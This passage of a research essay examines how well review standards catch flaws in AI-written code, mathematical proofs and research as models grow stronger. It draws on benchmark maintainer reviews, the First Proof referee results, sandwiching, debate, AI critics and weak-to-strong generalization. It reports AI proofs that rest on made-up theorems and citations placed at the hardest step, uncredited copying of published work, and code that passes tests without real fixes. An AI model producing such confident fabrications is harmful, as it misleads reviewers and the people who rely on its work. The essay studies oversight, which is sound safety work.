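The gap also seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5, that could be chance. Counting only models that were state of the art at release lowers the estimate to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend. Removing the adjustment for how the maintainers treated human work raises the original estimate to 15.5 points a year (standard error 4.6). The gap grew in Sphinx, a documentation tool, but appeared to shrink in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, although the scikit-learn estimate was noisy.

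Even if the gap really is widening, that wouldn't show that the tests had become less trustworthy. Suppose maintainers reject half of the changes that pass, whichever model wrote them. A model whose changes pass 40 percent of the time then has a gap of 20 points, and one whose changes pass 80 percent of the time has a gap of 40. The gap has doubled, but a passing change is no more likely to be rejected than before. To tell whether the standard is still valid, we need to know what share of each model's passing changes were bad, and how bad they were.

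We can partly judge how bad a rejected change was from the maintainers' reason for rejecting it. They could say that it didn't fix the problem, that it broke other code, or that it worked but was poorly written, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

- From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pass rate rose a lot, but so did the number of changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem.
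- From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose. But many attempts that would once have failed the tests now had only poor code quality against them.
- From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

The first of these steps looks like the dangerous case in the invented example, where errors that the standard misses replace errors that it used to catch. The later steps look much better, because a badly written change that works is a nuisance for maintainers but isn't a serious flaw for the purposes of a miss rate. For the later models, counting everything the maintainers rejected therefore overstates how much seriously flawed work the tests let through.

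General ability alone doesn't seem to explain this. GPT-5 came out after Claude Opus 4 but had substantially more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models did.

The 31 changes that had failed the tests covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests there should be more such cases. The difference may be partly because a maintainer can reject a change for poor style even when the tests that failed it were unfair. The sample is also small.

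All these figures have other limitations. Each model had a single attempt and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to comments. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The tasks were also small, with the human fixes changing about 17 lines of code on average.

### Proofs that nobody had published

Mathematics provides examples of the errors that more recent models make on harder work. In the First Proof project, research mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved themselves but not yet published, so no model can have seen the answers.

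The first batch of ten problems came out in February 2026. Anyone could spend a week on them, and nobody formally graded the results. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the organisers tried the problems on AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The systems gave confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct.

OpenAI tried an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that at least six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct, based on feedback from experts. Within a week the number fell to five. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company initially believed its proof of problem 2 was correct but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's staff had also helped the model by suggesting that it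 retry promising strategies and by picking the best of several attempts at some problems.

Six proofs are far too few to estimate an error rate. But the one that was wrong shows that an incorrect proof could look right to people well placed to judge it, at least until more mathematicians had read it.

The second batch, in June 2026, was much more rigorous. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems, with no human help. One was GPT-5.5 Pro, prompted once per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models to work on a problem. Two of them, ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. The third, Momus from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

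The systems produced 39 solutions, because a technical fault left ProofCouncil with nine instead of ten. Thirty mathematicians refereed them. Two or three experts in the relevant field read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A correct proof received a grade of minor revisions or better, however badly written it was. A proof with an error could receive minor revisions only if the referee felt sure that an expert could fix the error and that nobody would need to check the correction.

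| System | Solutions | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 6 |
| UCLA harness | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Momus | 10 | 1 |

That makes 17 passes out of 39, five of them essentially flawless. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey written in part by people who helped build the UCLA harness, warns against reading this as a 70 percent score for any one system, because it combines the results of four.

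Some of the passing work was very good. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about random processes took a different route from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. But some passing solutions had other faults. All three passing solutions to a geometry problem adapted a published proof by Richard Schwartz, the mathematician who contributed the problem. Two of them copied even the labels in his paper without citing it, for which a human author would have faced a charge of plagiarism.

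### Careful everywhere except at the hardest step

The referees repeatedly noticed that the AI solutions covered the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. One solution to a combinatorics problem explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. At crucial steps, solutions sometimes appealed to "standard arguments" or to a paper that didn't contain the result.

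GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, failed on five problems, and each failure fits this description:

| Subject | What the proof relied on | What the referees found |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Two key lemmas, with references | The references contain neither lemma, and a slightly weaker version of one of them is a form of an open conjecture |
| Metric geometry | A theorem quoted from an earlier paper, practically equivalent to the problem itself | The paper contains no such theorem |
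| Random processes | A published result about almost all starting points | The proof needed it for every starting point |
| Matroids (combinatorial structures) | "Standard arguments" and several well-known works | The arguments don't suffice and the works are irrelevant |
| Von Neumann algebras (an area of analysis) | A cited paper, in place of a proof of the main technical result | The approach could work, but needs a significant amount of further argument |

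The nonexistent references of 2025 persist in a sense, but they now appear where the result depends on them. An early system's paper might include a made-up citation in the related-work section, which you could delete without affecting the result. The metric geometry proof depends entirely on a made-up theorem. Its remaining steps are correct and easy, because almost nothing is left to prove once you grant the theorem.

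This changes how reviewers need to check a paper. Suppose a proof has 40 steps and one is wrong. A reviewer who checks ten steps at random has a one in four chance of finding the mistake, and will otherwise be impressed by ten careful steps. A reviewer who goes straight to the hardest step will probably find it, but has to know the subject well enough to recognise that step. So a standard that treats detail and care as signs of quality could work well on rushed, sloppy papers and badly on careful papers with a single wrong step.

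Some of the errors were still easy to find. Anyone who opened the cited geometry paper could see that the theorem wasn't there, and all three referees noticed. The error about random processes was harder to find. The problem was to show that a certain process can settle into at most one long-run pattern. The published result allows exceptional starting points with total probability zero, but the proof assumed there were none, a property described in the proof as its "key point". The editors remark that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the mistake.

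In another case, ProofCouncil left a gap in its solution to the matroid problem by asserting a fact that it wrongly claimed was in the literature. The referees spent a lot of time on it and concluded that the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and decided to reject it.

Momus, which passed only one problem, made many simpler errors. On two problems it tried to prove the opposite of the right answer. On the metric geometry problem it began with two inequalities that can't be right, because the two sides of each grow at different rates when you enlarge the shapes involved. Elsewhere it wrote sentences that made no mathematical sense.

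The comparison between Momus and GPT-5.5 Pro isn't quite fair, so it doesn't clearly show that stronger AI researchers move from plainly false statements to gaps behind respectable references. The organisers had tried out the problems on several models beforehand, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none had solved any of the ten. Since Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, its low score was partly a result of how the organisers chose the problems. Its developers also reported technical faults that corrupted some of its runs. Momus made errors of the second kind too, including an invented definition for which it cited a paper older than the general concept.

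The kind of error also depended on how people used a model. On the metric geometry problem, GPT-5.5 Pro alone cost about $10 and produced the invented theorem, in a solution that a reviewer could easily have believed. ProofCouncil, which worked mainly with the same model, cost $951 and also failed to solve the problem, but its solution included some real progress and a clear statement that the result was unproved. A laboratory that calibrates a standard on a model's work should therefore record how the model was used, because the same model may make a different mix of errors when it has more computation or a step for checking its own proof.

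### Whether the errors repeat

On the probability problem, GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness built on it went wrong in the same places, which would be unlikely if the model's errors were random. Both relied on essentially the same two lemmas and attributed them to works that contain neither. The referees constructed a counterexample to the harness's version of one lemma. On a problem in mathematical logic, the two systems gave similar solutions, which passed, and omitted the same relevant papers.

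Two cases are too few to show how often errors repeat. When they do, a referee's checklist becomes more useful, because people who have seen an error once can look for it next time. But a standard that accepts whatever two attempts agree on becomes less reliable, because both attempts can make the same mistake.

The other systems didn't share every error. ProofCouncil, also built on GPT-5.5 Pro, avoided the two lemmas and proved part of the probability result by a different route. Its answer was incomplete, but the referees judged the mathematics correct and passed it.

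### The third batch

In October 2026 the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems. The human solutions could be up to 12 pages long, up from eight in June. About 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and the attribution of earlier work separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026).

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) also changed the incentives by scoring correctness from −1 to 1, with a score of at least 0.5 counting as correct. A blank or openly partial answer scored zero, but a wrong proof could lose points, so the scoring penalized systems for wasting a referee's time.

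First Proof (2026) announced clearly better results. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, solved seven problems with a single prompt each, where GPT-5.5 Pro had solved five. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, solved nine and cost $1,888, down from about $3,200. Together, the systems solved all ten problems. A system based on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none, and all its solutions contained major errors.

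A harness doesn't always help. MerLean, which also used Astra, solved only four problems. Siege, supplied by Anthropic and running on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three, but it submitted only five solutions and left the other five problems blank. Reviewers can't mistake a blank answer for a correct one. If penalties for wrong answers teach systems to leave problems blank when they are unsure, a larger share of failures will be obvious, and reviewers using an old standard will have fewer hidden errors to catch.

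Citations were much better than in June but were still a weak point. The referees considered them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. These figures don't separate missing credits from made-up theorems, which do more damage.

GPT-5.5 Pro failed on five problems out of ten and Astra on three, so the odds of a flaw fell from 1 to about 0.43. By the formula for the odds after review, the referees' miss rate could have risen by a factor of 2.3 before accepted proofs became less reliable. This is at best a rough illustration, because each batch had only ten problems and *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two, since both the problems and the scoring changed.

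More importantly, nobody knows what share of the wrong proofs the referees passed in either batch, because First Proof treats their verdict as the ground truth. To measure that, the organisers would need proofs with errors they already knew about, such as errors they had planted.

Errors turn up in proofs after publication. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics with claimed full or partial solutions to hundreds of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and 14 others had needed repairs. It adds that repairs are normal in mathematics at this level. Four days is a short time to check hundreds of proofs, so these numbers are a minimum.

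### From code and proofs to alignment research

There is fairly strong evidence that the mix of errors changes from one model to the next, and that a standard's overall miss rate on an old model's work is therefore a poor guide to its miss rate on a new model's work. The evidence doesn't show that errors always get harder to catch. In the software study, one new model introduced more hidden faults, while later models introduced milder ones. In mathematics, a stronger model's proof could contain a fatal gap hidden behind a reference, but the newest models also produced more correct proofs.

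Most of this evidence comes from code and mathematics, where tasks are more clearly defined than in much of alignment research. The First Proof referees also had a human solution to compare with each AI solution, so they knew where the hard parts were.

The machine-learning papers that Beel and colleagues and Chen and colleagues studied are closer in form to alignment research, and most of the ten projects in the *MLR-Bench* experiments were about trustworthy AI. But both evaluations used models that are now well out of date, and many of the failures were experiments that didn't run or results that weren't real. We can't learn from them what is wrong with an alignment paper whose experiments are sound.

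In an alignment paper, the routine parts are the code, the statistics and the description of the experiment. The hardest step is usually inferring from the results how a more capable model will behave. If stronger AI researchers write alignment papers the way the referees say they write proofs, they will give that step too little argument, perhaps with a confident reference to earlier work that doesn't quite support it. Looking up the reference would still help. But no one has a finished solution to compare with the paper, so reviewers would have to find the weak step on their own, in work by a researcher who may know the subject better than they do.

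## What sandwiching experiments show about reviewers weaker than the author

Researchers can study reviewers who know less than the author without waiting for a superhuman author. They ask people who are worse at a task than a current AI model to judge the model's work, then compare their verdicts with those of experts. They call this design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the judges' and the experts'.

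### Putting the model in the middle

The idea of sandwiching comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her main example was health advice. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness and could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra wanted to find out how people who know less than a model can get its best work out of it and recognise that work.

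A full experiment has these steps:

1. Researchers pick a task on which the model is better than the judges but worse than experts.
2. They give the judges an aid. The judges might question the model, read another model's criticism of its answer, or watch two models debate.
3. The judges work with the model until they are confident in the results. The experts don't help, and the judges can't consult anything the experts have written.
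4. The experts then assess the results, which shows how often the judges were wrong.
5. The researchers improve the aid and try again.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that the goal is an aid reliable enough for people to use correctly on the first attempt, with no experts to correct them.

One reader of Cotra's post objected that businesses have had this problem for centuries. An owner who knows no law has to work with a lawyer to draw up a contract, and usually gets a worse one than an owner who is also a legal expert. Cotra granted in the same discussion that the problem might need new ideas, but thought that trying to solve it could produce them.

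### The first test

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the first test in simplified form. The judges could chat with the model but not retrain it, and questions with known answers replaced the experts.

The sandwiching experiments used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions, many of which need specialised knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The judges had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

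Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model and 100 without. In each group, one person did better alone than the model did. The experimenters left these two out, because the design needs judges who are weaker than the model. The other eight produced these results:

| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
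| Judges with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four judges with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The judges and the model did better together than either did alone, but the judges became too confident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, and only 81 percent of those answers were correct. If a laboratory had accepted only the answers its reviewers were surest of, almost a fifth of the answers it accepted would still have been wrong.

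The judges saw the correct answer after each question, so they could tune their methods to this particular model. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They also found it useful to ask for specific facts before an answer, and to ask about each option in a separate conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

Some of these lessons are now out of date. It made sense to distrust a 2022 model's arithmetic, but a reviewer who relied on arithmetic errors to spot bad work would find few in the research-level proofs that models wrote in 2026.

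### The same strategies with a different model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave these strategies to new judges as written guidelines. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the experimenters asked it directly beforehand. The participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

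The reviewers were right 55 percent of the time alone and 71 percent of the time after talking to the model, but they would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted all of its original answers.

We can also treat the participants as reviewers who accept or reject the model's answer. The model was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all, and participants reached the right answer on 72 of these, so they missed about 62 percent of the model's errors. Even the 72 successes overstate their skill, because in 20 of them the model supported the right answer this time. The participants also failed to accept about 18 percent of the model's correct answers. Their review therefore lowered the share of wrong answers from 25 percent of all the model's answers to about 20 percent of those they accepted.

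Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no clear overall advantage. In a second study, people checked a model's long answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the earlier judges' data and found that on MMLU, judges who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that the earlier judges did so much better partly by using a much simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy only works while judges know things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

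The two experiments aren't strictly comparable. The earlier judges had 100 questions to practise on, and Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which prior knowledge would be little help. But their questions better match the situation a laboratory will face when a researcher is stronger than its reviewers.

A meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI found that the combination typically did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So a reviewing arrangement that people validated while they were better than the AI could start to do harm after the AI overtakes them.

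### Giving the author an opponent

A reviewer who questions the author hears only one side, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is usually in this position. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

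*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy using stories from QuALITY. The judges couldn't see the story, but the models could read and quote from it, and a program checked that the quotations were real. In consultancy, the model argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Share of correct verdicts | Human judges | AI judges |
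|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

They then made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and choosing the one that another model rated most convincing. With AI judges, this raised the accuracy of debate and lowered that of consultancy. Extra persuasiveness helped the correct side more than the wrong side in debate, but in consultancy it mainly helped the model argue for wrong answers.

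This is some of the most direct evidence on whether a standard carries over to a stronger author. A laboratory that calibrated one-sided review on a less persuasive author would underestimate the miss rate for a more persuasive one. If it calibrated a debate the same way, the accuracy it measured might be lower than the accuracy with more persuasive debaters.

But the judges in this experiment lacked only information. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5 percent of the time. A reviewer of a research paper may have all the data and still not understand why the conclusion doesn't follow. The judges also needed the quotation checker, because without it a debater could have invented a different story to support the wrong answer.

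### When the judge lacks skill

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including some in mathematics, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. In the main experiments, the debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, while the judges were four models of different strengths, so the gap between judge and debater varied. In the text-only tasks without hidden information, the results were uneven:

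| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 (about as strong as GPT-3.5) | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (as strong as the debaters) | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates. If so, an aid that works at one gap in ability can fail at a wider one because the judge can no longer use it. Even the judges in the middle benefited little or not at all. The large gains from the story experiment mostly didn't extend to judges who lacked skill, though these judges weren't trained to judge debates and might do better if they were.

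A separate experiment varied the debaters and kept the judge the same. Stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts, which weakly supports this part of the earlier finding. The effect was clearer on tasks with hidden information than on the others.

Another of their tests, closer to research review, used consultancy in which the model argued for the answer it believed, as an honest but fallible researcher would. On the text-only tasks without hidden information, the model chose correctly 84 percent of the time. Judges found its wrong answers as convincing as its right ones.

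In the formula for the odds of a flaw after acceptance, this means that the miss rate equals the pass rate of sound work. The two cancel out, so acceptance provides no evidence about whether the work is correct. The judges' overall accuracy could still be high, because the author is usually right, and it would rise as the author improved. To find out whether a review procedure still works for a stronger author, a laboratory has to measure accuracy separately on the answers the author got wrong.

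When the model faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they also rejected somewhat more of its correct ones. That trade could be worthwhile for a safety claim, because accepting a false conclusion may do more harm than sending a sound paper back for more work.

### Critics that find real bugs and imaginary ones

An AI critic gives the reviewer a list of possible faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic OpenAI trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code so that it would know where some of the bugs were.

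CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors who typically had five years of Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code. For code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

But the critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Reviewers who worked with it wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone. They raised fewer false or trivial objections than the critic did by itself, but more than reviewers without it. McAleese and colleagues could make the critic more thorough by having it raise more objections, but then more of them were spurious.

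They also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. Contractors rechecked the answers it objected to, and in 24 percent of these cases they agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critique marked down only 6 percent of "flawless" answers as severely. The comparison favours the critic somewhat, because the 24 percent covers only answers it had objected to. About three quarters of its objections were also wrong or didn't matter much.

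A critic's objections, like rejections, are more often mistaken when the author is better. Reviewers will reject more good work if they follow these objections, but may miss real faults if they learn to ignore them.

McAleese and colleagues varied the size of the critic and found that larger critics missed fewer inserted bugs. They didn't vary the ability of the author, so the experiment can't show whether a given critic would catch the same share of bugs in a stronger author's code. The inserted bugs were also more severe and harder for people to find than the natural bugs they studied, a problem with all inserted errors. And the code was short, whereas a bug in a research project may depend on several files.

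### Where the research stood in 2026

Later experiments have moved towards more realistic tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) pairs a strong model with people who lack the software expertise to specify or check what they want. Expert evaluators who take no part in producing the result then judge how closely it matches what the user intended. This is a better model of delegated work than an exam question, but users have an advantage over research reviewers because they know, at least roughly, what they want, while a reviewer doesn't know in advance whether a scientific claim is true.

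In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported progress with these methods in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. It also identified no published work on how people could keep up with checking everything automated researchers produce.

The experiments that varied the capability gap between judge and author used short questions with known answers and models from 2024 or earlier. They give good reason to expect that a review procedure's accuracy changes with the gap, and one-sided review looks especially vulnerable. However, they don't provide an accuracy estimate that a laboratory could apply to reviews of a 30-page alignment paper. Other researchers have tried to model success rates as a function of the gap, but this also requires tasks with known answers.

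### When no expert is better than the author

Sandwiching requires an expert who knows more than the model. When an automated researcher is better than every human expert, a laboratory can no longer measure the miss rate by asking experts afterwards.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the problem with tasks that are hard for non-experts to judge but easy for specialists. The non-experts stand in for humanity's best reviewers, and the specialists' verdicts serve as the ground truth. If an aid lets non-experts reach the same verdicts, it might also help specialists judge a superhuman researcher.

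How well these results apply to future AI researchers depends on whether the gap between non-specialists and specialists resembles the gap between specialists and those researchers. The gaps may differ, since non-specialists lack knowledge and practice that other people have and could teach, while a future researcher might be ahead of specialists in some other way. The debate experiments suggest that the kind of gap matters, because debate helped judges a lot when they lacked information but little or not at all when they lacked skill.

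The stand-in also works only where specialists are reliable. If they make the same systematic errors as everyone else, the experiment will record their mistaken verdicts as the truth, and an aid that leads non-experts to the same mistakes will get a perfect score.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended, which avoids some of this difficulty. Reviewers could judge the model's proposed answer before seeing how the research turned out. The later result can then show where the experts or the reviewers were wrong, so nobody has to be a better researcher than the model.

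But this covers only questions that people have settled. There are also fewest of these for the newest models, since less research has appeared since their training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues note that experimenters could get more problems by using weaker models with earlier cut-off dates. That would help them develop a review procedure, but they would still have to show that it works for the stronger model.

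Another approach is to stop relying on a single expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to estimate an AI system's performance on tasks beyond any one expert's ability. The method uses weak supervision from people and doesn't need a full set of correct answers. It could extend sandwiching to work that crosses several fields, but people must still be able to contribute some reliable information about the answer.

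The hardest case is an argument that no human can follow. Bowkis and colleagues say this could happen if the argument uses concepts unlike any that people have, or if it relies on rules of thumb that an AI system learned from vast amounts of data.

Experiments can imitate part of the gap between a reviewer and a stronger author. The First Proof project has expert verdicts on 39 AI solutions to research problems in mathematics. Experimenters could show the same solutions to mathematicians from other fields and to students, with and without an AI critic or a debate. Many of these reviewers could not follow the arguments unaided. If aided verdicts stayed accurate even among reviewers whose expertise was further from the subject, that would be decent evidence that the aid can handle a wider gap. If accuracy fell steadily, the laboratory should expect a higher miss rate when the author is stronger.

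Still, specialists can follow those proofs, which use concepts that people invented and can explain to one another. An aid that translates between specialists and non-specialists may have no human terms for a concept that no person has.

The usual hope is to break such arguments into pieces that people can check. In alignment research, some pieces would still require judgement, such as how much researchers can learn about a far more capable model from an experiment on a small one trained to misbehave. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up the argument is useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far this holds for alignment research. Reviewers would also have to put the pieces back together, with the same risk of shared mistaken assumptions as when they combine findings from several papers.

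## What weak-to-strong generalization shows about learning from a flawed standard

Besides using a reviewer's verdicts to accept or reject papers, a laboratory can use them as training data, rewarding the next AI researcher for work like the papers that passed. The new researcher could end up better than the reviewer even though some of the verdicts are wrong. In December 2023, a team at OpenAI reported that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels consistently did better than the weaker model, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization.

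### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what will happen when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the more capable system. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest had taken about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The experiment has three steps:

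1. Train the small model on correct labels for a task, then have it label new examples. These weak labels include its mistakes.
2. Train the large model, called the student, on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do the task. This score is the ceiling.

Suppose the small model is right 70 percent of the time, the student 85 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent. The student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 75 percent:

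PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor) = (85 − 70) ÷ (90 − 70) = 0.75

A PGR of zero means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100 percent means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss" |
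| Chess puzzles (finding the best first move) | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling (predicting which chatbot answer people prefer) | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

The auxiliary confidence loss is an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even if the weak label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It made smaller students slightly worse, and it didn't help on every language task.

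The chess method resembles the plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. A small model labelled examples for a somewhat larger one, which labelled examples for the next size up, with two intermediate sizes before the largest. This worked much better than having the small model label examples for the largest one directly. But in preliminary tests the method helped only a little on the language tasks and didn't help with reward modelling.

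Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to setting an acceptance standard, because a reward model is a grader that developers train to reproduce people's judgments of quality. It also had the worst results. The extra training on the answers raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, but most of the gap remained. Burns and colleagues said they couldn't yet explain why reward modelling differed from the language tasks.

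### Why a student can do better than its teacher

One reason is that random mistakes average out. A reviewer might recognise papers with a certain flaw but enter the wrong verdict 20 percent of the time at random. Of 1,000 such papers, the reviewer rejects 800 and wrongly accepts 200. A model that learns from these verdicts can't predict which 200 were wrongly accepted, so its best guess is to reject every paper with the flaw. It can therefore learn a rule that gives the right verdict on all 1,000, including the 200 the reviewer got wrong.

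If a reviewer never notices that a comparison group is missing, all the papers with this flaw get the same wrong verdict, and the model learns to accept them. More verdicts from the same reviewer only reinforce the error. The mistakes of weak models are at least partly of this kind, because they depend on the example. Burns and colleagues say this makes them much harder to deal with than random noise.

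The student may also already know how to do the task from pretraining, in which case the labels may only need to indicate which of its knowledge people want it to use. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a simplified mathematical model to show how a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and use its own broader pretraining for harder features that the teacher can't capture. They also prove that a student can correct for its teacher's overfitting.

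*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes the puzzle of how a student with 60 percent accuracy could reach 75 percent by learning from a teacher with 70 percent. This makes more sense if the two know different things. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, cite that paper as evidence that the gain depends on how well teacher and student complement each other, not just on the teacher's accuracy.

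Their own theory covers students whose answers depend linearly on the labels. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 when it cannot represent the teachers' largest error and 6 when it can. A laboratory that picked the reviewer with the fewest errors to supply its training data could therefore end up with the worse student.

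Burns and colleagues found direct signs that students copied their supervisors' mistakes. With plain training, students often agreed with their supervisor noticeably more than the supervisor was right, so they must have learned some of its errors. When the supervisor was much weaker, students often improved at first and then got worse within one pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 points, but finding that point required correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also warns against training too long on weak labels, and finds that the weak model itself must generalize well and give reliable probabilities.

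More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But this may not hold when the supervisors are people. Future models will probably have learned from human text how people think and what mistakes they make, whereas the students in the experiment had no special reason to predict a small model's errors well. Many of the language tasks also probably appeared in some form in the pretraining data, which would make the right answers easier to bring out than knowledge no human has written down. Burns and colleagues point out both problems and say their results could be too optimistic.

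### When the mix of cases changes

A change in the kind of work submitted can also remove the student's advantage. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. Most cows are in pastures and most camels are in deserts, so a weak teacher may rely partly on the background. Photographs with an unusual background form a minority group.

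In their mathematical model, a student with enough labels always beats its teacher if the minority group makes up the same share of both models' data. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the difference grows. Experiments with image collections supported the theory. When the difference was large, results improved if the student was retrained on the examples it was most confident about.

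Reviewers of AI research could teach a model a shortcut in the same way. They might treat careful detail as a sign that a proof is sound, which becomes unreliable once flawed proofs are carefully detailed too. If they do, the next model will learn from their verdicts to judge proofs by their detail. The laboratory can't fix this by collecting more verdicts from those reviewers.

### Measuring the gain without correct labels

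It would be very useful to know how much a student has improved without needing the correct answers. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found conditions under which this is possible. They call the student's remaining disagreement with the weak labels after training the misfit, and prove that:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

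All three are average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

You can picture the proof geometrically. The sets of answers the student can produce form a region that contains the truth, but the teacher's labels may lie outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the labels. If the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside, this point is closer to the truth than the labels were, by at least the amount in the formula. The student improves on the teacher because the part of the labels it can't reproduce is all error.

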